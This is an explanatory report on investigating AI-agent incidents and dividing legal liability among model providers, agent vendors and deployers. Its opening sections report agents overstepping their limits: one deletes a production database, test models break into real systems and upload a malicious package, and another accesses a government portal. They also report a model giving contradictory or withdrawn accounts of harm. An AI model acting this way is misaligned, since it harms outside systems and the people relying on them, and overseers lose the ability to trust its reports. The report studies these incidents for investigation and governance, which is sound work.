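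The agent's motive is much harder to check, and a model's answers about what it was doing can be unstable. After several of its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused the transcript of one run at many points and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether it was causing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Some of its answers contradicted each other, so they could not all have been honest.

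These questions were asked mid-run, and of a different model from the one Crane used, so the percentages do not carry over to PocketOS. Anthropic also still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its newer methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But an investigator of the PocketOS deletion should treat the confession as a hypothesis and test it by replay. For example, the investigator could restore the agent to the moment before the deletion, add a line warning that the volume held production data, and count how often the agent still deleted it. If the warning made no difference, a mistaken guess about the test environment would be a poor explanation for the deletion.

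### What a vendor with full transcripts can find

Anthropic was investigating tests, built by an outside partner called Irregular, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

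Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have started an investigation themselves. Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic had every transcript, but its first search still missed an incident. In July it searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The fourth incident dated from January, at least six months before Anthropic found it. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU's AI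 Act, might already have deleted the record of it.

The July report concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief, which it had based on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Three experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript had changed its view:

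- It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of actions.
- It restarted the run just before the model committed to uploading the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs.
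- It added a line stating outright that the target was a live system on the public internet. The model then never used its original route to upload the package, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The second experiment matters most for anyone reading a trace. The model's written reasoning suggested that it attacked because it took the internet for a simulation. Yet when Anthropic weakened that belief, at least as the model expressed it, the attacks continued at the same rate. Finding this out required a replay, which only a company with both the transcript and the model could have run.

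Anthropic's investigation still had limits. It did not find a single root cause in the model's training. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model invented the replies from outside systems, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic was also judging its own product, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis, and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with the option of more.

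The transcripts are least useful for dividing responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular. The July report blamed a misunderstanding between the two, said neither had known about the misconfiguration, and listed checks that both could have made. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". These statements are compatible, but the first describes a shared failure and the second puts the fault on Irregular's side. To choose between them, an investigator would need to know what Anthropic had asked for and what Irregular had promised, which no model's transcript records. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to get repairs made quickly, but it does not settle who should compensate the victims.

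### The cost of late notice

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. The agent tried to get data from one Australian health agency, failed, and turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

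| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

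Because of the delay, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it for almost three months. If Services Australia kept its server logs for 60 days, it would have had no record of the visit by the time the email arrived, and would have had to rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI was solely responsible for the 29 days between its internal record and its email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation.

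What the agent did on the portal is still in dispute. OpenAI said in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code directed visitors to an entrance that required no login. He suggested that the files written to the server might have been charts, which the portal had long produced on request.

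The archive is good evidence that the entry point was open, but it doesn't contain the commands the agent sent once inside. If the server carried out the agent's instructions, as OpenAI described in its email, the agent did more than read a public page. The activity logs could show whether it did, but neither side had released them when Martin wrote on 25 September. By then the government had set up a task force and was considering a referral to the police.

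The accounts also conflict on whether the model accessed credentials (passwords and similar secrets). In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that it had, whereas iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reported that it had.

Outsiders can sometimes identify the company behind an agent without the company's help. Martin describes how Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a website-scanning service to find agents probing other sites in May and June, and linked them to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. This method can establish whose agents were probably involved, but not what instructions they had.

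### A stolen token

In the Salesloft Drift case of August 2025, the harm came from stolen credentials, not from a decision the agent made. Drift was a chat agent that companies put on their websites, and its vendor, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let it read and update those companies' customer records at Salesforce. Intruders stole the tokens and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

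No single company's logs were enough to reconstruct the theft. Google's security researchers found that the intruders had deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's event logs survived, so customers could still work out which records had been taken. Those logs showed valid requests from Drift, and investigators needed network addresses and the names of the programs making the requests to distinguish the thieves from the real agent. Google's Mandiant unit had to examine Salesloft's own systems to learn how the tokens had leaked. It found that the intrusion had begun months earlier in the company's GitHub account.

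Investigators needed the tool information on Ezell and colleagues' list, especially how the agent got access and whose credentials it used. A complete trace of Drift's conversations would have helped very little, and starting with the agent's reasoning would have misdirected the investigation.

### The cases against the list

In the other three cases an agent did act, and the public evidence varies a great deal:

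| What Ezell and colleagues ask for | PocketOS | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The command and the later confession, but not the full trace | Full transcripts inside Anthropic, one of them public | Held back by both sides as of 25 September |
| System documentation and access | The model's name and a few quoted rules | Full access for Anthropic, and wide access agreed for METR | An internal agent without the usual safeguards |
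| Tool information | Railway's description of the token and the API | The misconfigured connection, found afterwards | Archived website code and OpenAI's email |

Only Anthropic's investigation comes close to meeting the list. One company held the model, the transcripts and the instructions, an advantage that investigators of a commercial pipeline are unlikely to have. In the PocketOS incident, these were spread across at least three companies. The public evidence establishes the sequence of events and Railway's part in it, because Railway described its own system in detail, but it is not enough to separate Cursor's contribution from Anthropic's. Crane put off the question of whether the model or the software around it was responsible.

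None of these cases is like the cancelled order, where several vendors' agents made separate mistakes. The PocketOS incident involved four companies but only one agent, and each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single model working alone. So nobody had to work out which agent acted, which is what most of the methods in the earlier sections are designed to determine.

### Who paid, and what never becomes public

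Crane wrote on the Saturday that he had contacted lawyers. Two days later he announced the recovery and proposed working with Railway to improve its tools. Neither his post nor Railway's mentions compensation. The rental companies that spent the weekend on emergency manual work had no direct contract with Cursor, Anthropic or, as far as Crane's account shows, Railway.

One open dispute between a model provider and an agent vendor in 2026 was about supply rather than harm, but disputes like it could still damage an investigation. Forkast reported that OpenAI invoked a change-of-control clause against Cursor in August, after SpaceX bought the company that makes it, with a shut-off date of 12 November. Anyone who needed to replay a Cursor agent that had used one of OpenAI's models would need help from two companies in dispute with each other.

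All these incidents are public because somebody chose to disclose them. Crane was angry and wanted to warn other customers. Anthropic searched its records after a competitor's disclosure, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI. A manufacturer and a vendor that settled a claim over a bad credit check would have good reason to keep it private. The supplier whose order was cancelled might never learn that agents had been involved. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent sudden, visible harm, such as a database deleted in nine seconds, compared with wrong decisions that look like ordinary business.

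For the same reason, nobody can calculate from these reports how often agents cause harm. The July search is a rare exception, because Anthropic gave the number of runs it examined. Six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. But the search missed some transcripts, and the rate applies to models instructed to hack something, so it wouldn't help estimate how often a credit agent raises a false flag.

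Incident databases have the same selection bias. Ezell and colleagues note that the main ones rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, and contain almost none of the logs or system details that an investigator needs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a project that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. The inferred causes can only be as reliable as the reports. For example, one entry on PocketOS in the AI Incident Database repeats Crane's claims that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that its backups were not real backups, both of which Railway disputes. A model that read only that entry would probably blame Railway too much.

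Surveys of companies that use agents avoid part of this problem because they also reach companies that have published nothing. The Strata and Gravitee surveys mentioned earlier both found large gaps in how well companies could trace or monitor their agents. But Strata sells identity software and Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so both gain if customers worry about such gaps. The surveys also rely on self-reports. A company that says it can trace its agents' actions may never have had to prove it to a vendor's lawyers, and the PocketOS case suggests that doing so could be hard even when everyone agrees on which command did the damage.

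## How the law divides liability among vendors whose part is known

Suppose the investigation of the cancelled order succeeded, and everyone accepts that Vendor A's agent matched only the supplier's name before it reported fraud, Vendor B's agent used last year's accounts, and Vendor C's agent approved both flags without asking for the missing evidence. Suppose too that all three vendors are liable to the supplier, which is far from certain. A court would still have to decide how much each vendor owes.

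### How a court sets the shares

A court first considers whether it can divide the loss by cause. If Vendor A's flag had cost the supplier $50,000 by delaying the order for three days, and Vendor B's flag had then cost another $550,000 by cancelling it, each vendor would be liable for the part it caused. The actual $600,000 loss came from a single cancellation, so a court can't divide it this way, and lawyers call it an indivisible harm.

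American courts usually divide responsibility for an indivisible harm by comparative fault, in which a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage. The main guide is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that binds a court only if the court adopts it. Its two factors are the nature of each party's risky conduct, including how much the party knew about the risk, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. In England, judges apply the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which requires a "just and equitable" division based on each party's responsibility for the damage, and they also consider both blame and causal importance.

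Suppose the court assigns 50% of the fault to Vendor C, 30% to Vendor A and 20% to Vendor B. The Shapley value gave C two thirds and the other two a sixth each. It had to treat A and B equally because their flags had the same effect. A court can assign more to Vendor A because accusing a company of fraud because of its name, as A did, is a worse lapse than using old accounts, as B did.

These percentages measure the fault of companies. Software owes no legal duties, so the court has to decide whether Vendor A was careless in building, testing or describing its agent. If Vendor A had tested the agent thoroughly, published its rate of false flags and warned customers to check every flag, the court might assign it no share of the fault for the same false flag.

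### When one vendor cannot pay

If the shares are $300,000 for Vendor C, $180,000 for Vendor A and $120,000 for Vendor B, the supplier is paid in full under any rule as long as all three can pay. The rules give different results if Vendor C is insolvent.

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The supplier collects a total of $300,000 from A and B and loses the rest. Under joint and several liability, the supplier may collect the whole loss from any one liable company, so it can get all $600,000 from B. B can then claim contribution, a payment from the others toward what B paid above its own share.

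If A has to contribute only its own $180,000, B is left paying $420,000 for 20% of the fault. Some American states avoid this by reallocating the insolvent company's share in proportion to the fault of the rest. A and B have 30 and 20 points, so A takes three fifths of C's $300,000 and B takes two fifths:

| Rule, with Vendor C insolvent | Vendor A pays | Vendor B pays | Supplier recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
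| Several liability | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, B pays first and A contributes only its own share | $180,000 | $420,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several, with C's share reallocated | $360,000 | $240,000 | $600,000 |

The Restatement sets out five systems that American states use, including hybrids of these rules, without recommending one. In Texas, for example, a defendant is normally jointly and severally liable only if its share is greater than 50%. Vendor C, at exactly 50%, would owe only its own half even if it were solvent, but at 51%, it would be liable for all the damages. In California, at least in cases of personal injury, property damage and wrongful death, liability is joint and several for economic losses such as medical bills, but only several for pain and suffering.

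The supplier's own fault can also reduce what it recovers. Suppose it had sent an outdated balance sheet, and the court assigned 10% of the fault to the supplier, 27% to A, 18% to B and 45% to C. Its claim would fall to $540,000. If C were insolvent, the Restatement's version of reallocation would spread C's $270,000 share among the remaining parties, including the supplier, which would recover about $491,000. An English court would also reduce the claim for the supplier's carelessness, but would then let it collect the full $540,000 from either A or B.

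Most disputes settle, and a settlement can also change the total the supplier recovers. If the supplier settles early with Vendor A for $50,000, the Restatement's preferred rule subtracts A's full 30% share from the claim against the other vendors, so the supplier can recover at most $470,000. In states that subtract only the money received, it can still recover the full $600,000. A supplier that settles before anyone has traced the failure therefore has to guess how large a share it is giving up.

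### Suing the manufacturer first

The supplier might not need to trace anything. It had an order from the manufacturer, and if the manufacturer had no right to cancel, the cancellation was a breach of contract. Liability for breach of contract does not usually depend on carelessness, so the supplier could win without knowing that AI agents were involved. The manufacturer would then need the logs and replays to recover its money from the vendors.

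If the terms of the order let the manufacturer cancel at any time, this claim fails and the supplier has to claim against the vendors instead. It has no contract with them, so the usual claim is negligence. The supplier must prove that a vendor owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused a loss of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable.

Causation is the easier part here, despite the two false flags. American courts generally treat each of two sufficient causes as a cause, even though neither passes the but-for test. Foreseeability should not be much of an obstacle either, because a lost order is the obvious result of a false fraud report. Vendor A might argue that it could not have foreseen that the review agent would review nothing. But courts mostly ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence, and one party's foreseeable carelessness does not normally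 excuse another's.

The duty of care is much harder to establish. The supplier lost money, but nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Under the American economic-loss rule, a company is usually not liable in negligence for purely financial harm to a stranger. The rule exists because financial losses spread easily. The supplier's own suppliers may also have lost sales, and so may theirs. The Restatement on apportionment also covers only injury, death and damage to tangible property, so a court would have to consult its own state's law before applying the Restatement's rules to the $600,000.

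The rule has exceptions. One covers careless information, but it mainly protects people who relied on the information, and the manufacturer, not the supplier, relied on the flags. California has sometimes gone further. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder for business lost through slow renovation work, although the builder's contract was with the restaurant's landlord. The supplier is in a similar position, because careless work for somebody else naturally harmed one identified company. More recent California decisions have read the *J'Aire* exception narrowly.

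A defamation claim may be better. Vendor A's agent told the manufacturer that the supplier was committing fraud, which was false and damaging. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award against a credit agency that had wrongly told five subscribers that a builder was bankrupt. Vendor A could raise a defence, because defamation law has defences for reports made in good faith to someone with a proper interest in them. The claim is weaker against Vendor C, which has the largest share of fault, because its agent only wrote "approved".

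### Components chosen during the run

If a pipeline injures someone, product liability law may apply. American law makes the seller of a defective product liable for injury and property damage without proof of carelessness, though courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. Under the component-parts doctrine, the seller of a sound component is not liable for a dangerous finished product unless the seller substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect.

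The doctrine assumes that somebody designed the finished product and could have tested it. That assumption is less clearly true when an orchestrator picks agents during the run. For example, a warehouse's orchestrator might select an outside vendor's agent to estimate the weight of a load. The agent estimates weights well for cardboard boxes, but the load is steel drums, so the estimate is far too low and a forklift tips over. The agent worked as its vendor intended, and no person at any company chose to use it for drums.

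The closest thing to a designer is the company that configured the orchestrator and decided which agents it could choose from. Holding that company responsible fits the doctrine's purpose, because the company could have limited the choice or tested the likely combinations. But unlike a valve, the agent received a description of the job, and it accepted a request that mentioned steel drums. If the vendor could have built the agent to refuse such requests, a court might find the agent defective or treat the vendor as having taken part in the integration. The agent's published description would also matter, because wording like "Estimates the weight of any load" invites this use.

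### Vendors as agents in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another party's behalf and under that party's control. A software vendor can be an agent in this sense, though its software can't. The leading American test of whether a vendor can be an agent is a lawsuit over job applications.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and he was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability under federal statutes that define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2024). The court rejected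 his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency, and found that he had not shown any intent to discriminate.

Judge Rita Lin looked at the job that employers had delegated. The statutes do not distinguish between delegating it to a person and to software, according to the passage quoted in Nelson Mullins' *AI Agency Liability*. The law firm Seyfarth reports that she contrasted Workday with the makers of spreadsheets and email programs, which employers also use in hiring but which do not take part in choosing whom to hire.

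In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law depends on its customers' liability. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. In July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the federal age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. These rulings concern which claims may proceed, and none decides whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

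In June 2026, a judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over data from its bias testing because attorney-client privilege protected it. A vendor that has its lawyers direct its testing may be able to keep the results out of a later case, so that others can't use them to prove it was careless.

The case for treating vendors as legal agents is weakest on control, because a customer usually can't see inside the software or direct how it works. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that control means having the right to direct, whether or not the customer uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch off features, audit results and override a rejection. That is a fair reading of the Restatement on agency, but customers have most of those rights against almost any software company. Chang therefore needs a second test to distinguish Workday from a database vendor, and uses how much weight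 the software's output carries in the decision. By that test, Vendors A and B look more like Workday than like a spreadsheet maker, because a single flag cancels an order.

The supplier would still gain little from the Mobley ruling, because no statute makes "any agent" of a purchaser liable for treating suppliers badly. Under ordinary law, a legal agent is liable to an outsider only if it breached a duty owed to that outsider, so the supplier would again face the economic-loss rule. The manufacturer would not automatically be liable for its vendors' carelessness either. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, but usually not for the negligence of independent contractors, and Chang notes that some courts require much more control before treating a legal agent as an employee.

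### California's AB 316

A vendor might also argue that nobody at the company did anything wrong because the agent acted by itself. California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting as a defence that the system autonomously caused the harm. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The Legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes the law as largely preemptive because no court had yet tested the defence.

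The manufacturer used all three vendors' agents, so it could not argue in its defence that any of them acted autonomously. Nor could each vendor make that argument about its own agent. But the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Vendor A can still argue that Vendor C's engineers were careless, but it would have to assign the fault to the company, since Vendor C's agent is neither a person nor an entity.

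The industry group TechNet objected that AB 316 would create strict liability and give courts no guidance on comparing fault among several parties. The first objection seems wrong, because a claimant must still prove negligence or some other ground of liability. The second is right, because the bill has no rule for dividing a loss among a model provider, an agent vendor and a deployer. The Legislature's analysis adds to the confusion with an example in which careless navigation software injures a pedestrian. It states that the pedestrian's damages would be reduced in proportion to the fault of other parties, such as the carmaker, and cites *Li v. Yellow Cab*, but that case was about reducing damages for the claimant's own fault.

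It is also unclear how far a defendant can use an agent's autonomy to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In California, a defendant can no longer avoid liability by arguing that its agent acted by itself, but may still be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. That second argument will matter most for unusual failures. It will not work for false flags from a fraud screener, which are too ordinary.

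### The English legal statement

England has no equivalent statute, but it has a detailed statement of how existing law probably applies. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Six barristers drafted it with a wider group of experts. It covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately, according to the taskforce's page for Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Courts don't have to follow it. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, calls it "substantial and authoritative", though he was a member of the expert group.

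The taskforce reasons that an AI system is not a legal person, so liability must fall on a person or company. Contracts will usually settle which one, and negligence matters where no contract does, according to the summary in Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. An employer is liable for an employee who misuses AI, but this vicarious liability does not extend to the acts of the AI tool itself, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights the taskforce's conclusion that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

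Two parts of the statement bear on the cancelled order. The first concerns harm that would have happened anyway. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, explains that English law can hold several wrongdoers liable for a "material contribution" to damage when none of them was a but-for cause, and that the taskforce sees no reason not to apply this to AI. Vendors A and B could not then escape liability just by arguing that the other's flag would have caused the harm anyway.

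In the second example, an NHS Trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* reports that the Trust cannot delegate its duty to protect its patients, so it can't avoid liability by showing that the fault was the developer's. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* adds that this holds even if the Trust took all reasonable steps. The Trust would have to pay the patient and then seek contribution from the developer under the 1978 Act.

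The manufacturer in the cancelled order may not be able to do the same, because the Act allows contribution only from someone who is also liable to the injured party for the same damage. The Trust can probably meet this condition, since a developer whose faulty tool injures a patient may well owe that patient a duty of care. For financial loss, English law requires a "special relationship" in which one side took on responsibility to the other, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, which covers the taskforce's January draft. The vendors never dealt with the supplier, so they may owe it nothing. In that case, the manufacturer has no statutory claim against them, even if the logs clearly show their mistakes, and has to rely on its contracts.

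One helpful precedent is *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords held that an employer owed a former employee a duty of care when it wrote him a reference, even though the reference was for another company. A credit flag resembles a bad reference, but unlike the employer and its former employee, Vendor B and the supplier had no direct relationship.

### What the contracts decide

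Companies that buy and sell agents mostly divide liability in their contracts, before anything goes wrong. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's loss, such as a third party's claim over a vendor's mistakes. A liability cap limits what a company can owe, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Other clauses exclude whole kinds of loss, such as lost profits.

Suppose the manufacturer pays the supplier $600,000 for breach of contract and then turns to its vendors. Their contracts cap liability at $50,000 for Vendor C and $100,000 each for A and B. Each cap is lower than what the vendor would owe for its share of the fault, so the manufacturer recovers $250,000 at most. It bears the other $350,000, although the court put none of the fault on it. Vendor C pays only a twelfth of the loss, even though it was half to blame. A perfect trace would not change these figures unless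 it showed conduct that the caps did not cover, such as fraud.

The caps do not bind the supplier, because it never agreed to them. If the supplier has a good claim against Vendor C in tort, it can seek the whole $600,000. If the manufacturer promised in its contract to indemnify Vendor C against claims by third parties, Vendor C can then recover what it paid the supplier from the manufacturer. The 1978 Act preserves contractual rights to an indemnity, as well as express terms that regulate or exclude contribution.

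Contracts rarely link the vendors to one another. Vendors A, B and C each signed with the manufacturer and may not have known that the others were involved. Any claim between them depends on the general law of contribution, and therefore on whether each was liable to the supplier.

A&O Shearman describes developers of AI applications, such as agent vendors, as a "squeezed middle", caught between what they promise customers and what model providers will accept. If a defect in one provider's model produced both false flags, Vendors A and B could each owe the manufacturer $100,000 and recover almost nothing from the provider. Under their contracts, the loss would fall on the companies least able to find or fix the defect.

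### Who can prevent harm and who can pay for it

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt offers a forward-looking alternative to comparative fault, in which liability depends on each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. This is appealing for a long chain of companies because a court or legislature could apply it without reconstructing every step of a run.

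In the cancelled order, the two halves of the criterion give different answers. Vendor C could have prevented the loss by making its agent reject flags without evidence. The integrator could have kept the evidence attached, and the manufacturer could have required a person to approve cancellations. The model provider may have the most money, but it could not have known the order existed. Making the provider bear the loss would get the supplier paid but give Vendor C less reason to fix its agent.

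Resources do matter, because a right to $300,000 from a company with no assets is worth nothing, as the calculation with an insolvent Vendor C showed. Requiring agent vendors to carry insurance would address that problem more directly than shifting liability to the richest party. Kolt's criterion seems more useful to a legislature deciding which kind of company should be liable first than to a court dividing one loss.

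### Whom lay people treat as the cause

In many American cases a jury sets the percentages, so ordinary ideas about causation can decide how much each company pays. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on those ideas with British and American participants. In each, people read a story in which someone hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. The basic versions had one person and one AI system:

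| Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The person asks the AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells the person to make money by hacking | 84 | 56 |
| The AI asks the person to make money, and the person chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

When the person asked only for money, participants mostly blamed whichever party chose to hack. But when one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little freedom to refuse. If so, a jury might be lenient toward an agent that did just what its manufacturer configured it to do, and hold the manufacturer responsible instead.

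Two further experiments are more relevant to vendors. In one, the story included the company that developed the AI, and participants rated the company as highly causal, though it was far removed from the hacking. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the other, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, the tool scored 78 and the model 69, and the user's score fell from 51 to 25 even though the user had done nothing different.

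That last result matters to the manufacturer's lawyers because jurors may assign the manufacturer a smaller share of liability if they hear about a fraud agent, a credit agent, a review agent and the models behind them, rather than "the manufacturer's AI system". An agent vendor may also be assigned a larger share than its model provider simply because its software took the final step.

However, the experiments differed considerably from a trial. Participants rated each party separately, so their scores were not shares of a loss. They received no legal instructions and had no other jurors to argue with. Every story was about a crime, whereas the vendors in the cancelled order were only careless. In England, a judge would normally decide such a case without a jury and would have to explain how they divided liability.

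## What the law does when the evidence cannot say which vendor was at fault

A court can divide a loss by fault only after someone has proved who did what. Suppose that in the cancelled-order example, the manufacturer deletes its logs after 30 days, and the supplier's lawyers first write to it on day 40. Everyone accepts that Vendors A and B were careless, that both their agents raised false flags, and that the orchestrator cancelled the order because of the first flag it opened and never read the other. But the logs are gone, so nobody can tell which flag that was, or whether the evidence behind it reached Vendor C's agent. Assume also that the vendors owed the supplier a duty of care, although that is doubtful for a purely financial loss.

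### The standard of proof

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that each disputed fact is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. Recovery is therefore all or nothing. If the supplier shows a 51% chance that the orchestrator opened Vendor A's flag, it can recover its whole loss from Vendor A, but at 49% it recovers nothing from that vendor.

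With the logs gone, the orchestrator is equally likely to have opened either flag. The supplier can show only a 50% probability that each vendor caused its loss, so its claims against both fail, although one of them certainly caused it.

Statistics alone may not be enough to establish which vendor was at fault. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off course at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts still rejected her claim, because the licence made it likely that the bus was the company's but did not prove it. Vendor B's lawyers would cite that case if the supplier's only evidence were that 60% of the pipeline's false flags came from Vendor B.

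The claim against Vendor C depends on what Vendor C promised. If it promised that its agent would reject any flag without evidence, the agent failed whether or not the evidence arrived, and the supplier doesn't need the missing log. If the contract was silent on missing evidence, the supplier would probably have to prove that the evidence arrived, which it can't do.

### Machine evidence in American courts

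If some records survive, a judge has to admit them before a jury can weigh them. Logs are the easiest to admit. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a log needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a computer-generated record, so no witness has to authenticate it in court. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a certificate covers authenticity but not reliability. Vendor C could therefore still argue that a certified log was wrong.

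Another part of Rule 901 lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the system that produced it gives accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a committee memo from October 2025 cautioned that abolishing this provision could have unintended effects on simple machine-generated evidence. A list of timestamps would be one example.

The purpose of the evidence also matters. If the supplier offers Vendor B's credit flag only to show that the agent raised it, nobody needs to know whether the agent was right. But Vendor B might offer the same flag to show that the supplier was a bad risk, and it would then be using the agent's output in place of an expert's opinion.

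Under Rule 702, a judge may admit expert testimony only after finding it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to meet this standard for the tool. But Furman explains that the rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. For example, a paralegal might paste a trace into a failure-attribution tool and bring the printout to court without knowing how the tool works.

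Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The committee published a draft in August 2025. After mixed comments, it decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule, and wrote a revised version to study further. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its output, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. LCJ wants the committee to consider whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at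 trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

The note attached to the revised draft is a good guide to how a judge might treat a model's verdict on a trace. It lists questions such as whether anyone has validated the tool in circumstances close to those of the case, whether someone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. The published benchmarks contain no commercial disputes, so they do little to validate a tool for one. The note also suggests that courts should usually exclude the output of a process nobody can explain, unless validation studies show a low error rate. Current tools often name the wrong agent in natural failures, so their error rate would probably count against them too.

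A replay has a better chance. An expert would present it under Rule 702, with the number of runs, the comparison group and the margin of error. American courts also generally require an experiment to resemble the original event closely, and a measured rate of agreement between the restored pipeline and the original log is good evidence of that resemblance. But with the logs deleted, the expert has no recorded state to restore and could show only how often each agent raises a false flag against similar suppliers, which raises the same problem as in *Smith*.

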